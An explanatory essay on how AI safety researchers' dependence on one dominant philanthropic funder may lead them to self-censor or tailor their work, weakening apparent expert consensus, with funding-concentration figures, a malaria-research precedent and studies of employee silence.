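# How dependence on funders distorts expert feedback in small research communities

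## Funders, grantees and the argument from dependence

Research funders regularly ask experts how well the funder treats applicants, what it should fund, and what the facts of the field are. In a small field, many of those experts depend on the funder for their income. Funder dependence is the degree to which a person or organisation would suffer if one funder stopped paying. People who need a funder's money may not tell it what they think, so anyone who treats their answers as independent may overestimate how much the field agrees.

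Funders have raised this worry themselves. Levine (2018), writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, said that potential grantees "often fear that giving critical feedback could jeopardize their funding", and that its staff met little pushback by default. In Schusterman Family Philanthropies' *3 Ways to Strengthen Your Relationship with Grantee Partners* (2019), a staff member with nearly four years in foundation work struggled to recall the best feedback a grantee had offered, then realised the question had seldom come up.

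### How a research grant works

The money comes from a donor, typically a wealthy person or family. Large donors usually set up a foundation, a legal body whose purpose is to give money away, or take advice from an organisation that selects recipients for them. Programme officers, employees who each cover one subject, do much of the selecting. They look for promising people, talk to them, and argue inside the organisation for funding them. A grant is a fixed sum for a stated purpose and period, which the recipient (the grantee) does not have to pay back. When the period ends, the grantee applies for a renewal or finds money elsewhere.

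Funders choose grants in different ways. Under the MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Application Process*, a programme officer invites the applicant to draft a proposal that fits a particular programme strategy, so the funder's view of the field comes before the applicant's plan. *Grantmaking Decisions* describes some boards that vote on each grant after a staff presentation and others whose approval is mostly a formality.

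Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how the funder, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants. A grant investigator identifies a candidate, consults senior colleagues, and then spends one to three months on an investigation that takes about 20 hours of the candidate's time. Senior staff then approve or reject the grant. They recommend approved grants to a body that holds the money and makes its own legal checks. More than 99.5% of the grants that staff approved have gone through.

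In practice, a few identifiable people decide which grants to make. Under a 2017 addition to Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking, and otherwise relied heavily on the officer's judgement. Fewer people are now involved. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work reported that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

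For most grants, the investigator also stays in touch with the grantee after payment, commonly every six months. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* describes one programme in which grants normally run for two years and the renewal review starts at least three months before the end. A grantee whose renewal fails often receives one more year of funding, at the funder's sole discretion. If a grantee complains to the funder at the twelve-month call, the same office therefore begins its renewal review about nine months later.

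### AI safety and its largest funder

Work on AI safety aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Companies and governments pay for some of it. Among philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving is "the biggest funder in the space by far", according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers last updated in November 2026 by Manifund, a small online funding platform. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped the couple give over $4 billion across all causes and has supported AI safety since 2015. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026.

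Some organisations rely almost entirely on one funder. The Tarbell Center runs fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists eleven funders, but 89% of the $26 million on record came from Coefficient Giving. This may change soon. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

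Roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, and far fewer led projects or were known outside their own organization. The number of roles each person fills matters more than the size of the field. The same few hundred people apply for grants, review other people's applications, advise funders, and answer the surveys that outsiders use to learn what the field thinks.

The research organisation FAR.AI, for example, advises one of its own funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. According to Manifund, FAR.AI also sits on a panel that gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund non-binding opinions on disputed grants to others. The advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme includes Percy Liang of Stanford, whose work Coefficient Giving has supported;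 Ajeya Cotra, who left Coefficient Giving's staff in 2025; and JueYan Zhang, who runs his own fund.

Personal ties also connect funders and grantees. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff are active in the communities it funds or have close personal ties to them, and it requires investigators to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might pose a conflict. Such rules guard against favouritism but do little for a grantee who would rather not criticise a friend's project, or who suspects that the friend will review her next proposal.

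### Three kinds of expert feedback

Expert feedback can concern the funder's conduct (it takes too long to decide), its strategy (it backs the wrong agenda), or matters of fact (how large a risk is). Candour about each has different consequences for the expert, and an invented case shows why. Suppose Orla runs a six-person group that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. One foundation pays four of the salaries, and her grant is up for renewal in the spring.

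A grantee's last grant arrived five months late, and she lost a good recruit because of it. If she tells her programme officer, she may annoy him and will reveal that her group had no reserves, but she risks little else. Other grantees have probably made the same complaint, the delay is documented in everyone's email, and the foundation would already like to be faster.

Orla also thinks that the foundation spends too much on testing AI systems and too little on securing them against theft, but saying so would mean arguing against her own budget. She has this reason to stay quiet even if the funder is fair-minded, and it may be a stronger reason then, because a fair-minded funder might act on what she says. She could criticize another part of the portfolio instead, but the people who work there are her colleagues and sometimes her reviewers.

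Then she is asked in a survey how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe within twenty years. Her honest answer is 1%, and her programme officer has said 15% in public. The foundation has an AI programme because it believes the risk is large, so an answer of 1% next to her name could look like a lack of commitment, even though she hasn't been asked to criticise anyone and one answer among two hundred will hardly change the average. She can also easily raise her answer, because she is unsure of her estimate, 5% does not feel like a lie, and no record will show that she believed 1%.

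So grantees' honesty on one subject is a poor guide to their honesty on another. When a reader of Levine's post suggested prizes for grantees who had changed the funder's mind on something important, Open Philanthropy replied that it often wanted smaller feedback on how its processes affected grantees, though it also welcomed criticism of its strategy. A funder can receive frank, useful complaints about its paperwork for years and still know little about what its grantees think of its beliefs.

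### Identified, confidential and anonymous feedback

The risk of being candid also depends on who can connect an answer to a person. Feedback is identified when the funder knows who gave it, as in a telephone call with a programme officer. It is confidential when the person collecting it knows who gave it but does not tell the funder. It is anonymous only when nobody, including the person collecting it, can work out who gave it. University research offices distinguish confidential from anonymous data in the same way. NDSU's *What is the difference between anonymous and confidential?* (2024), for example, reserves "anonymous" for data that not even the researcher can trace.

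Leaving out names does not achieve this by itself. The University of Maine's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* warns that age, occupation and years in the job may together identify someone in a small sample. Claremont McKenna College's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* gives the example of a hypothetical online survey of the college's professors, in which an Asian-American woman in her early fifties thinks she is anonymous, but colleagues could identify her from those details and her department. Likewise, a form that asks for Orla's specialism, her seniority and the size of her group may describe only her, and a written remark about a grant that came five months late would identify her even without those details.

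### The argument in five premises

The case for distrusting reported agreement in such a field runs as follows.

1. Many of the field's experts depend on one funder.
2. They expect criticism of that funder to cost them.
3. Some of them therefore withhold or soften their views, or tailor their work.
4. The usual ways of collecting expert views do not undo this.
5. Reported agreement among these experts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

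Self-censorship means withholding or softening a view because expressing it might have bad consequences for oneself. Tailoring means changing the work itself, whether its topic, wording or plan, to fit what a funder seems to want.

Premise 1 requires evidence of how much grantees depend on a funder, not just a list of who has received grants. A tenured professor who loses a grant loses a project, while an organisation that gets nine-tenths of its income from one source may have to close if it loses that source. Dependence is largely determined by the outside option, meaning the best funding or job a person could get if the present funder withdrew. Some safety researchers have very good outside options. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) notes that people the funder tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies.

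Premise 2 concerns what grantees expect a funder to do, which may differ from what it would actually do. A foundation that has never punished a critic still has a problem if its grantees believe that it might. Levine's account is useful here because a funder gains nothing by admitting that people fear it, but the account is one organisation's impression from 2018. Grantees can also see that a researcher can lose funding over public statements. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation over a researcher's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". In the notice that Manifund quotes, the fund does not describe the statements as criticism of itself, so the episode does not establish whether criticising a funder would have the same result.

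Levine's evidence for premise 3 supports the claim that grantees tailor their proposals better than the claim that they withhold criticism. When staff told a grantee that an activity seemed like a good idea, the grantee would occasionally return with a major proposal to do it, despite thinking it was a bad idea and knowing more about the subject than the funder. Staff could see those proposals, but they couldn't see criticism that grantees kept to themselves. Nor would a lack of pushback show that grantees were afraid, since contented grantees would also give little.

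Levine also lists remedies that bear on premise 4: building trust, asking outright for complaints, sending grantees a survey that allows or requires anonymity, and seeking out people "too powerful to care what we think". Levine partly concedes the argument by including the last remedy, which treats independence as a reason to expect the truth. Levine's post reports no test of whether the other remedies work.

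Premise 5, the conclusion, does not imply that the experts' shared view is false. If Orla would have written 5% on the form whether she believed 1% or 5%, a reader learns very little about the risk from her answer, and the risk may still be 5% or higher. The size of the discount depends on how many respondents are in her position and how far they move their answers, and neither number follows from the five premises alone.

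The main rival explanation is that experts in the field agree with the funder, and with one another, because the same arguments and evidence persuaded them. Coefficient Giving explains its own views this way. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes a long-standing conviction that the theoretical case for catastrophic risk is sound, and says that test results from newer AI models increasingly support that case. Its chief executive reports in the 2025 letter that he at first doubted whether work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that year after year he expected AI progress to slow and it did not. Fear of losing a grant explains little about his change of mind, since he helps decide who gets grants. His case is therefore evidence for persuasion, though it cannot show why grantees agree.

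Persuasion and fear can also affect the same person, as when a researcher sincerely thinks the risk is serious but still rounds her estimate up before signing it. A funder may also have chosen people who already agreed with it, in which case neither persuasion nor fear is needed to explain the agreement. Still, persuasion and fear would produce different results. If grantees agree because they were persuaded, they should give the same answers on a truly anonymous form as they give their programme officer. Experts who know the evidence equally well but have never taken the funder's money should also agree with it about as often as its grantees do, though such experts are hard to find in a field this small.

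## One large funder and few alternatives

Coefficient Giving's size does not by itself prove that the field's experts depend on it. Funding concentration is the extent to which a field's money comes from few sources, whereas dependence is how much a single grantee needs a particular funder. A field could have ten foundations of equal size, each paying the full budgets of ten different research groups. Each foundation would supply only a tenth of the money, but every group would close if its own funder left. Another field could get 70% of its research money from one foundation that funds only professors whose universities pay their salaries. Funding would be highly concentrated, but nobody's livelihood would depend on that foundation.

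A rough measure of a grantee's dependence on a funder is the share of her budget she would lose if the funder left. That share is s(1 − r), where s is the share of her budget that the funder pays and r is the fraction of that money that others would replace in time. Orla's foundation pays four of the six salaries in her group, so s is two-thirds. If nobody else would pay, she would lose two-thirds of her group. If other funders would take over three of the four salaries, she would lose one-sixth. Lists of past grants help in estimating s, but r is harder to estimate because it depends on what other funders would do if the foundation left.

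### How concentrated the money is

In its November bulletin, Manifund estimates what each philanthropic funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | 2026, expected ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
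| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
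| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| Total | 566.2 | | 1,852 | |

Economists summarise such a list with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 when one funder gives all the money and 1/n when n funders give equal amounts. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's share is 409/566.2 = 0.722, and its square is 0.522. The squares of the other seven shares add 0.019, for an index of 0.54. For 2026, Coefficient Giving contributes 0.292 to the index, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018, Longview 0.012 and everyone else 0.008, for a total of 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. This is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

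These figures are less precise than the decimals suggest. Manifund reached the $409 million by adding two of Coefficient Giving's public funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. With Coefficient Giving's own, narrower total of $351 million, its share of the 2025 money would be 69% and the index would be 0.50. Some money is counted twice because one funder on the list sometimes gives to another, though Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture.

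The 2026 column also depends heavily on the figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund estimated the foundation's $250 million from its statements about its plans, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's expected share is 62% and the index is 0.42, so including this new funder accounts for nearly half of the apparent fall in Coefficient Giving's share.

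Counting donors instead of funders changes the result only slightly. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also paid $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He pledged about $5 million more to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors fund projects together. Adding those sums to Coefficient Giving's billion gives 56%. But twelve part-time recommenders choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, and fifteen evaluators advise donors at Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving's programme officers choose neither set of grants, so a researcher who has fallen out with hers might still get Moskovitz's money through one of the other two.

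### What a grantee could get elsewhere

A monopsony is a market with one buyer and many sellers. The usual example is a town with a single employer, where workers accept low wages because their only alternative is to move away. AI safety has more than one buyer of research, so it is at most a partial monopsony. The theory's best-known prediction is that a profit-seeking monopsonist buys less and pays less than it would under competition. That prediction fails in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving reports that it encourages grantees to ask for larger budgets, including higher salaries. But a research group with no other funder is still in the weak position of a seller in a monopsony, and has to accept delays, conditions and judgements that it could otherwise refuse.

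How weak that position is depends on what other funding a group can get, which is less than the bulletin's totals suggest. Funders other than Coefficient Giving expect to give $852 million in 2026, but most of them seek out their own grantees. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, Macroscopic leaves most proposals unanswered, and Longview has no open call. Six funders accept general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million, a sixth of the $852 million, and about $34 million of that is Moskovitz's money. One of the other funders may approach a well-connected group, but the group can't rely on that when planning its payroll.

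Large organisations have the fewest alternative funders. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade it. That is about $35 million a year, roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all 88 of its grants in 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is to receive $68 million over three years. Manifund's grants stop at $500,000 and Macroscopic's at $15 million, so very few funders could replace Coefficient Giving for Redwood or Epoch. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that safety infrastructure such as Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

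Growth can make a group more dependent on a large funder. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people with budgets to give away on its platform gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million. Hardly any of the many donors who could have supplied the original $143,000 could supply a grant of that size.

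Individuals need much less money, but their alternatives are not fully separate from Coefficient Giving either. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 small grants a year until 2024, but recorded only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale this year, had made 1,276 by November. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, over a third of the $71 million that BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised. In September, Coefficient Giving also transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot. Someone who applies to BlueDot to avoid Coefficient Giving may therefore still receive Coefficient Giving's money.

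Having only one large funder also deprives applicants of information. According to *GiveWell for AI Safety*, the director of CAIP, which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, claimed not to know the funder's criteria. A refused applicant has to guess whether the plan was weak or one reader disliked it, because there are no other funders of similar size whose decisions on the same proposal could help her tell.

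Some grantees have several large funders, even though funding in the field is highly concentrated. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes one example. How well having several funders protects FAR.AI depends on how much each gave and whether the others would give more if one withdrew.

### Jobs at AI companies

A serious objection to all these figures is that they leave out AI developers, which employ many safety researchers, and governments, which employ some. If companies and governments together spent as much on safety as philanthropists do, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 54% to 27%. An engineer whom Redwood lays off may find a better-paid job within weeks, and for someone like her the philanthropic share greatly overstates the harm one funder could do.

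The objection is weaker for organisations and for people whose skills AI companies do not want. A director can take a job at an AI company but can't bring her organisation and its research agenda. Reporters who cover the industry, policy researchers who argue for regulating it, and organisers of training programmes have fewer openings at these companies, and some would have to give up the work they care about.

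Company employees are not always independent of the funder either. The Coefficient Giving letter describes the funder's early support for MATS, a training programme whose alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. A past fellowship does not make anyone dependent, but the hope of a future grant might. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders that offers new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It thinks that staff at leading AI companies in particular could do more good by starting their own projects, so a researcher planning to leave her company may already be a prospective grantee.

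Researchers who move to a company also trade dependence on a funder for dependence on an employer, whom they have reasons not to contradict. Premise 1 therefore holds for many nonprofit organisations, most strongly for the large ones and the people who run them, but it is doubtful for engineers in demand and professors with tenure. Readers of a survey of "AI safety experts" would need to know how many respondents came from each of these groups.

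### The malaria memo

Researchers have complained about a dominant funder in a field where that funder's share was much smaller. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) describes a memorandum about the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation that Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief, wrote to his director general in late 2007. Kochi called the foundation's money crucial but wrote that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" in which each member's funding was linked to that of the others. He wrote that independent reviews of research proposals were becoming hard to get because "each has a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others".

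Kochi's example was a treatment that gave babies an older malaria drug, Fansidar, alongside their vaccinations at two, three and nine months. Early studies found that it cut malaria cases by about a quarter. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could cause rare but deadly reactions, and resistance to it was spreading. Kochi wrote that when WHO scientists hesitated to recommend the treatment, the foundation and the scientists it backed responded with "intense and aggressive opposition".

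Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that it did not second-guess the scientists it supported or hold them captive, and that it encouraged a lot of external review. This does not answer Kochi's main complaint, because a foundation can sincerely want outside reviewers in a field where few people are independent of it. A WHO spokeswoman addressed the complaint more directly, saying that the memo gave the view of one department and that the committees that set policy included scientists whom the foundation did not finance. An outsider could check the claim about the committees by counting those scientists.

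Kochi had a stake in the dispute because he was defending the WHO's authority over health policy. The foundation had just given $105 million to create an institute that would judge treatments and rank health systems, tasks that the WHO regarded as its own. The institute's director, Christopher Murray, in turn accused the WHO of depending on its funders, saying that a new body was needed because governments put pressure on it.

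Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, agreed with the memo but believed that scientists feared the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, and not the foundation itself. Yamada called his description of her inaccurate. If Attaran was right, a funder could reduce dependence by letting several people decide on the same kind of grant, without giving up any of its share of the field's funding.

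The malaria researchers had more alternative funders than the memo might suggest. *Control of malaria and other vector-borne protozoan diseases in the tropics* reports that the Gates Foundation provided 30% of the world's malaria research money in 2009 and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided 19%. If no other funder gave more than the NIH, the concentration index was between 0.13 and 0.22, well below any estimate for AI safety. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the malaria figures include government and company spending and the AI safety figures do not.

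Yet the largest alternative, the NIH, had ties to the foundation. According to Crosscut's *'The Lancet' critique of the Gates Foundation* (2009), Rabinovich sat on a key board within the NIH, which had received $57 million from the foundation over a decade, and the WHO ranked fourth among the foundation's grantees. The foundation also commissioned *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (Moran, Guzman and colleagues, 2009), a survey of global spending on medicines for neglected diseases. The researchers compared the larger grants that funders reported with what recipients said they had received, which makes a biased count unlikely. Still, it was quite hard for a malaria scientist to find someone with no connection to the foundation.

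In *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a letter to *The Lancet*, some recipients of the foundation's major malaria awards disputed a critical analysis of its grants and disclosed their funding. Their support is weak evidence that grantees in general were content, since discontented ones had less reason to write. But they also argued that the critics had ignored money passed on to other organisations, and readers can check that against the grant records, whatever the writers' motives.

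A funder can also steer an organisation while providing only a small share of its income. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* reports that the Gates Foundation supplied 9.5% of the WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. Over half of the $5.5 billion the foundation gave the WHO from 2000 to 2024 went to vaccine projects and polio. The WHO would survive losing this money, but its polio staff might lose their jobs. A team can therefore depend heavily on one funder even when the organisation's funding looks diversified.

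### The case for a second large funder

An obvious remedy for dependence on one funder is another funder of similar size. Suppose donors have an extra $1 billion a year for AI safety. They could give it to Coefficient Giving, give it to another existing funder, or set up new funders. Those choices would change the expected 2026 budgets as follows.

| Where the extra $1 billion goes | Coefficient Giving's share | Largest funder's share | Index |
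|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70% | 70% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 35% | 44% | 0.32 |
| One new funder | 35% | 35% | 0.26 |
| Five new funders of equal size | 35% | 35% | 0.16 |

Supporters of a second large funder argue that a grantee whose renewal failed could turn to another organisation big enough to become her main supporter. A project that one programme officer misjudged could get a second assessment, and a scandal or change of priorities at one foundation would not endanger the whole field. They add that funders could specialise, since the checks that suit a $100 million grant are far too slow for one of $100,000.

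However, two funders would investigate many of the same groups, and each candidate would have to go through a second set of interviews. The two might also fund the same work by accident unless they compared their plans. These are real drawbacks, but one benefit of the duplicated work is an independent second judgement. Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is the main limit on its growth, so a second team could distribute more money, provided that it did not simply hire the first team's staff.

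A new foundation might well hire from the same circle as existing funders, because people who know the field and have made grants before are scarce. They already move between funders. Michael Belinsky left Schmidt Sciences, where he led its AI safety programme, for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Jacob Trefethen went there from Coefficient Giving to lead its work on treating disease. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and also evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons. A new foundation with staff from this circle would give grantees a second source of money, but perhaps not an independent judgement of their work. The money would help a grantee who fears one particular officer, but it would change little for one whose view is unpopular throughout the circle.

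The most theoretical objection to having more funders concerns harmful projects. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning agents who can each go ahead with a project alone. Each agent estimates the project's value with some random error. If the project is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the probability that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Adding funders therefore makes it more likely that the most optimistic one is badly wrong.

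In their example, the project's true value is −1 and funders' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a single funder would fund the harmful project about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder backs it rises to 29% with two funders and about 50% with four. In AI safety, such a project might be research that speeds up the development of dangerous systems more than it helps anyone control them.

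The same arithmetic also supports having more funders. A single funder wrongly rejects a good project with a true value of +1 16% of the time, while two independent funders both reject it only 2.5% of the time. Whether the second funder does more good than harm depends on how many proposals are harmful and how much worse it is to fund a harmful one than to miss a good one.

The objection is even weaker because AI safety already has more than one funder. If thirteen funders could each afford a small, harmful project, the chance that at least one backs it is 89% in this model, and a fourteenth funder raises that to 91%. An extra funder adds more risk for expensive projects. If only three funders can afford one, a fourth raises the chance from 40% to 50%.

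The worry about hiring from one circle and the worry about harmful projects also weaken each other. The formula requires the funders' errors to be independent. If the new funder's staff share the old one's training and assumptions, the two will mostly make the same mistakes, so the second will add few harmful projects, but it will also fund few good ones that the first wrongly rejected.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence and reasoning, and that each become more cautious as the number of others who could act grows. In one version of their model, when two agents could act, each should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at more than 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. Funders who followed this advice would fund fewer harmful projects. But they would also discuss applicants with one another, and a researcher who had annoyed one funder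 could find that the others had heard about it. To preserve her chance of getting funding elsewhere, funders would have to share evidence about a project's risks without sharing their opinions of her.

### New donors from the AI companies

Whether a second large funder appears may depend on people who became rich from AI. Smith reports that Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimates the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors give away a tenth of that each year, it will come to about $40 billion annually, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, though only part of it would go to AI safety. Little of this money had arrived by summer 2026. In July, Manifund observed that all the field's big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been active in it for a long time.

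New donors may leave funding decisions with the same few people. Smith expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, and it is expanding its advice to major philanthropists. If hundreds of Anthropic employees give through it, it will depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, but its grantees will still depend on the same programme officers, who will control a larger share of the field's money, as in the first row of the table above.

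Growth at the OpenAI Foundation would barely change the index, but it would change the kind of dependence. A grantee who now worries about a foundation's opinion of her research might instead worry about a foundation that owns part of the company she studies. Some funders try to avoid such conflicts of interest. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default donate their shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in their policy grants. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said he had basically no idea how much the new donors would give through it, because they are separate individuals.

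Adding many independent foundations would not necessarily make grantees less dependent. New funders often like to create their own organisations, and if each paid the whole budget of those it created, AI safety would come to resemble the field of ten foundations and a hundred captive groups. The concentration index would fall, but each grantee would still depend on one funder. To reduce that dependence, new funders would have to cover part of the budgets of groups that Coefficient Giving already supports, or make it known that they would fund those groups if it withdrew.

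## Why a dependent expert stays silent

An expert who depends on one funder has a lot to lose, but premise 2 also requires her to believe that criticism might make her lose it. Most research on this belief concerns employees and their bosses. Employee silence means withholding ideas, questions or concerns about work from people who could act on them. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations make it widespread. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account for general readers, they traced it to top managers who fear negative feedback and hold unstated beliefs, such as that employees are self-interested and that dissent is unhealthy. Employees under such managers come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both. Morrison and Milliken also warned that managers may mistake silence for consensus.

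A promise of confidentiality may reassure an expert who stays silent because she fears her funder, but it does nothing for one who thinks the funder made up its mind years ago. The second expert would need to see the funder change a plan because somebody objected to it.

### What employees fear

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business degrees. Thirty-four (85%) recalled at least one time in their current organisation when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Another quarter could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of these could discuss a particular task but not wider concerns about the organisation. Orla, similarly, can complain about a late grant more easily than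 about the foundation's strategy.

Twelve of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven feared damaging relationships they relied on, ten thought speaking up would change nothing, nine feared retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight did not want to harm or embarrass someone else. Many gave more than one reason. If grantees have similar fears, a foundation that kept a promise never to cut a critic's grant would remove only the fear of retaliation. Other grantees could still think of her as difficult, and some of them will review her next proposal.

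These numbers are better evidence of which reasons are common than of how common silence is. The interviewees had volunteered for a study of when people speak to their superiors, which may have attracted people with a story to tell, and a single incident in several years was enough to count someone in the 85%. It may matter more that 26 of the 34 said their colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A boss who asked several of these employees separately could have heard the same reassuring answer from each.

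### The expected cost of speaking

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weights each possible outcome by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose a critic runs a group with a budget of $1 million and sees a 3% risk that criticising a funder will lose her its grant. If the funder supplies 70% of her budget, the expected cost of speaking is 0.03 × $700,000 = $21,000. If it supplies 10%, the expected cost is $3,000. If speaking would also bring her a private benefit of $5,000, perhaps from a faster renewal, she will stay silent in the first case and speak in the second. Her opinion of the funder is the same in both cases, and the funder may never have retaliated against anyone.

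Other funders reduce the cost if they would replace some of the lost money. In general, she speaks if

b > p × s × (1 − r) × B,

where b is her private benefit, p the risk she sees, B her budget and s(1 − r), as before, the share of it that she would lose once other funders had stepped in. If other funders would replace three-quarters of the 70%, her expected cost falls to $5,250, and she is still just better off silent.

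The formula also gives the risk at which she would change her mind. With no replacement funding, the critic who gets 10% of her budget from the funder will speak as long as she thinks the risk is below 5%, while the one who gets 70% will speak only if she thinks it is below 0.7%, or about 1 in 140. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.7%, a funder would need a record of about 420 critics, none of whom lost a grant. To show that it is below 5%, about 60 would be enough. In a field as small as AI safety, even a funder with a perfect record could not use it to reassure its most dependent grantees.

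An expert may also stay silent because she doubts her criticism will change anything, which lowers its expected benefit. Suppose a policy change would be worth $50,000 to her and she thinks her criticism has a 10% chance of bringing it about, so the expected benefit is $5,000. If she thinks the chance is only 2%, the expected benefit falls to $1,000, and she stays silent even when the funder supplies only a tenth of her budget. An expert with little to fear may therefore say as little as a dependent one, and a second large funder would not change that.

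In addition, most of the benefit of good criticism goes to other people. If correcting a funder's mistake would be worth $2 million to the whole field, a 10% chance of correcting it is worth $200,000, more than nine times the dependent critic's expected cost. But she would bear all of that cost and receive only a small part of the benefit.

The calculation leaves out some important factors. Losing 70% of a budget could close a group, which would harm its director more than the lost money alone. Milliken and colleagues add that frightened people recall information that fits their fear and so overestimate the danger. Some people, however, criticise a funder because they think doing so is right, whatever the consequences for them.

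### Beliefs that people do not test

Employees often judge the risk of speaking up without direct evidence. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They first interviewed people in a large corporation, who held back even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to check whether the same beliefs occurred elsewhere, and in two further studies developed measures of five of them. These measures helped explain who stayed silent, even after accounting for other known causes.

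One of the five beliefs is that nobody should raise a problem without solid proof or a ready solution. Another is that managers feel they own current practices and will take a challenge to them as an insult. A third is that speaking up harms careers. Knoll, Neves and colleagues write in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that people apply such beliefs automatically and stop checking them once learned. Silence also keeps the beliefs from being tested, because someone who never criticises her boss never finds out how he would have reacted.

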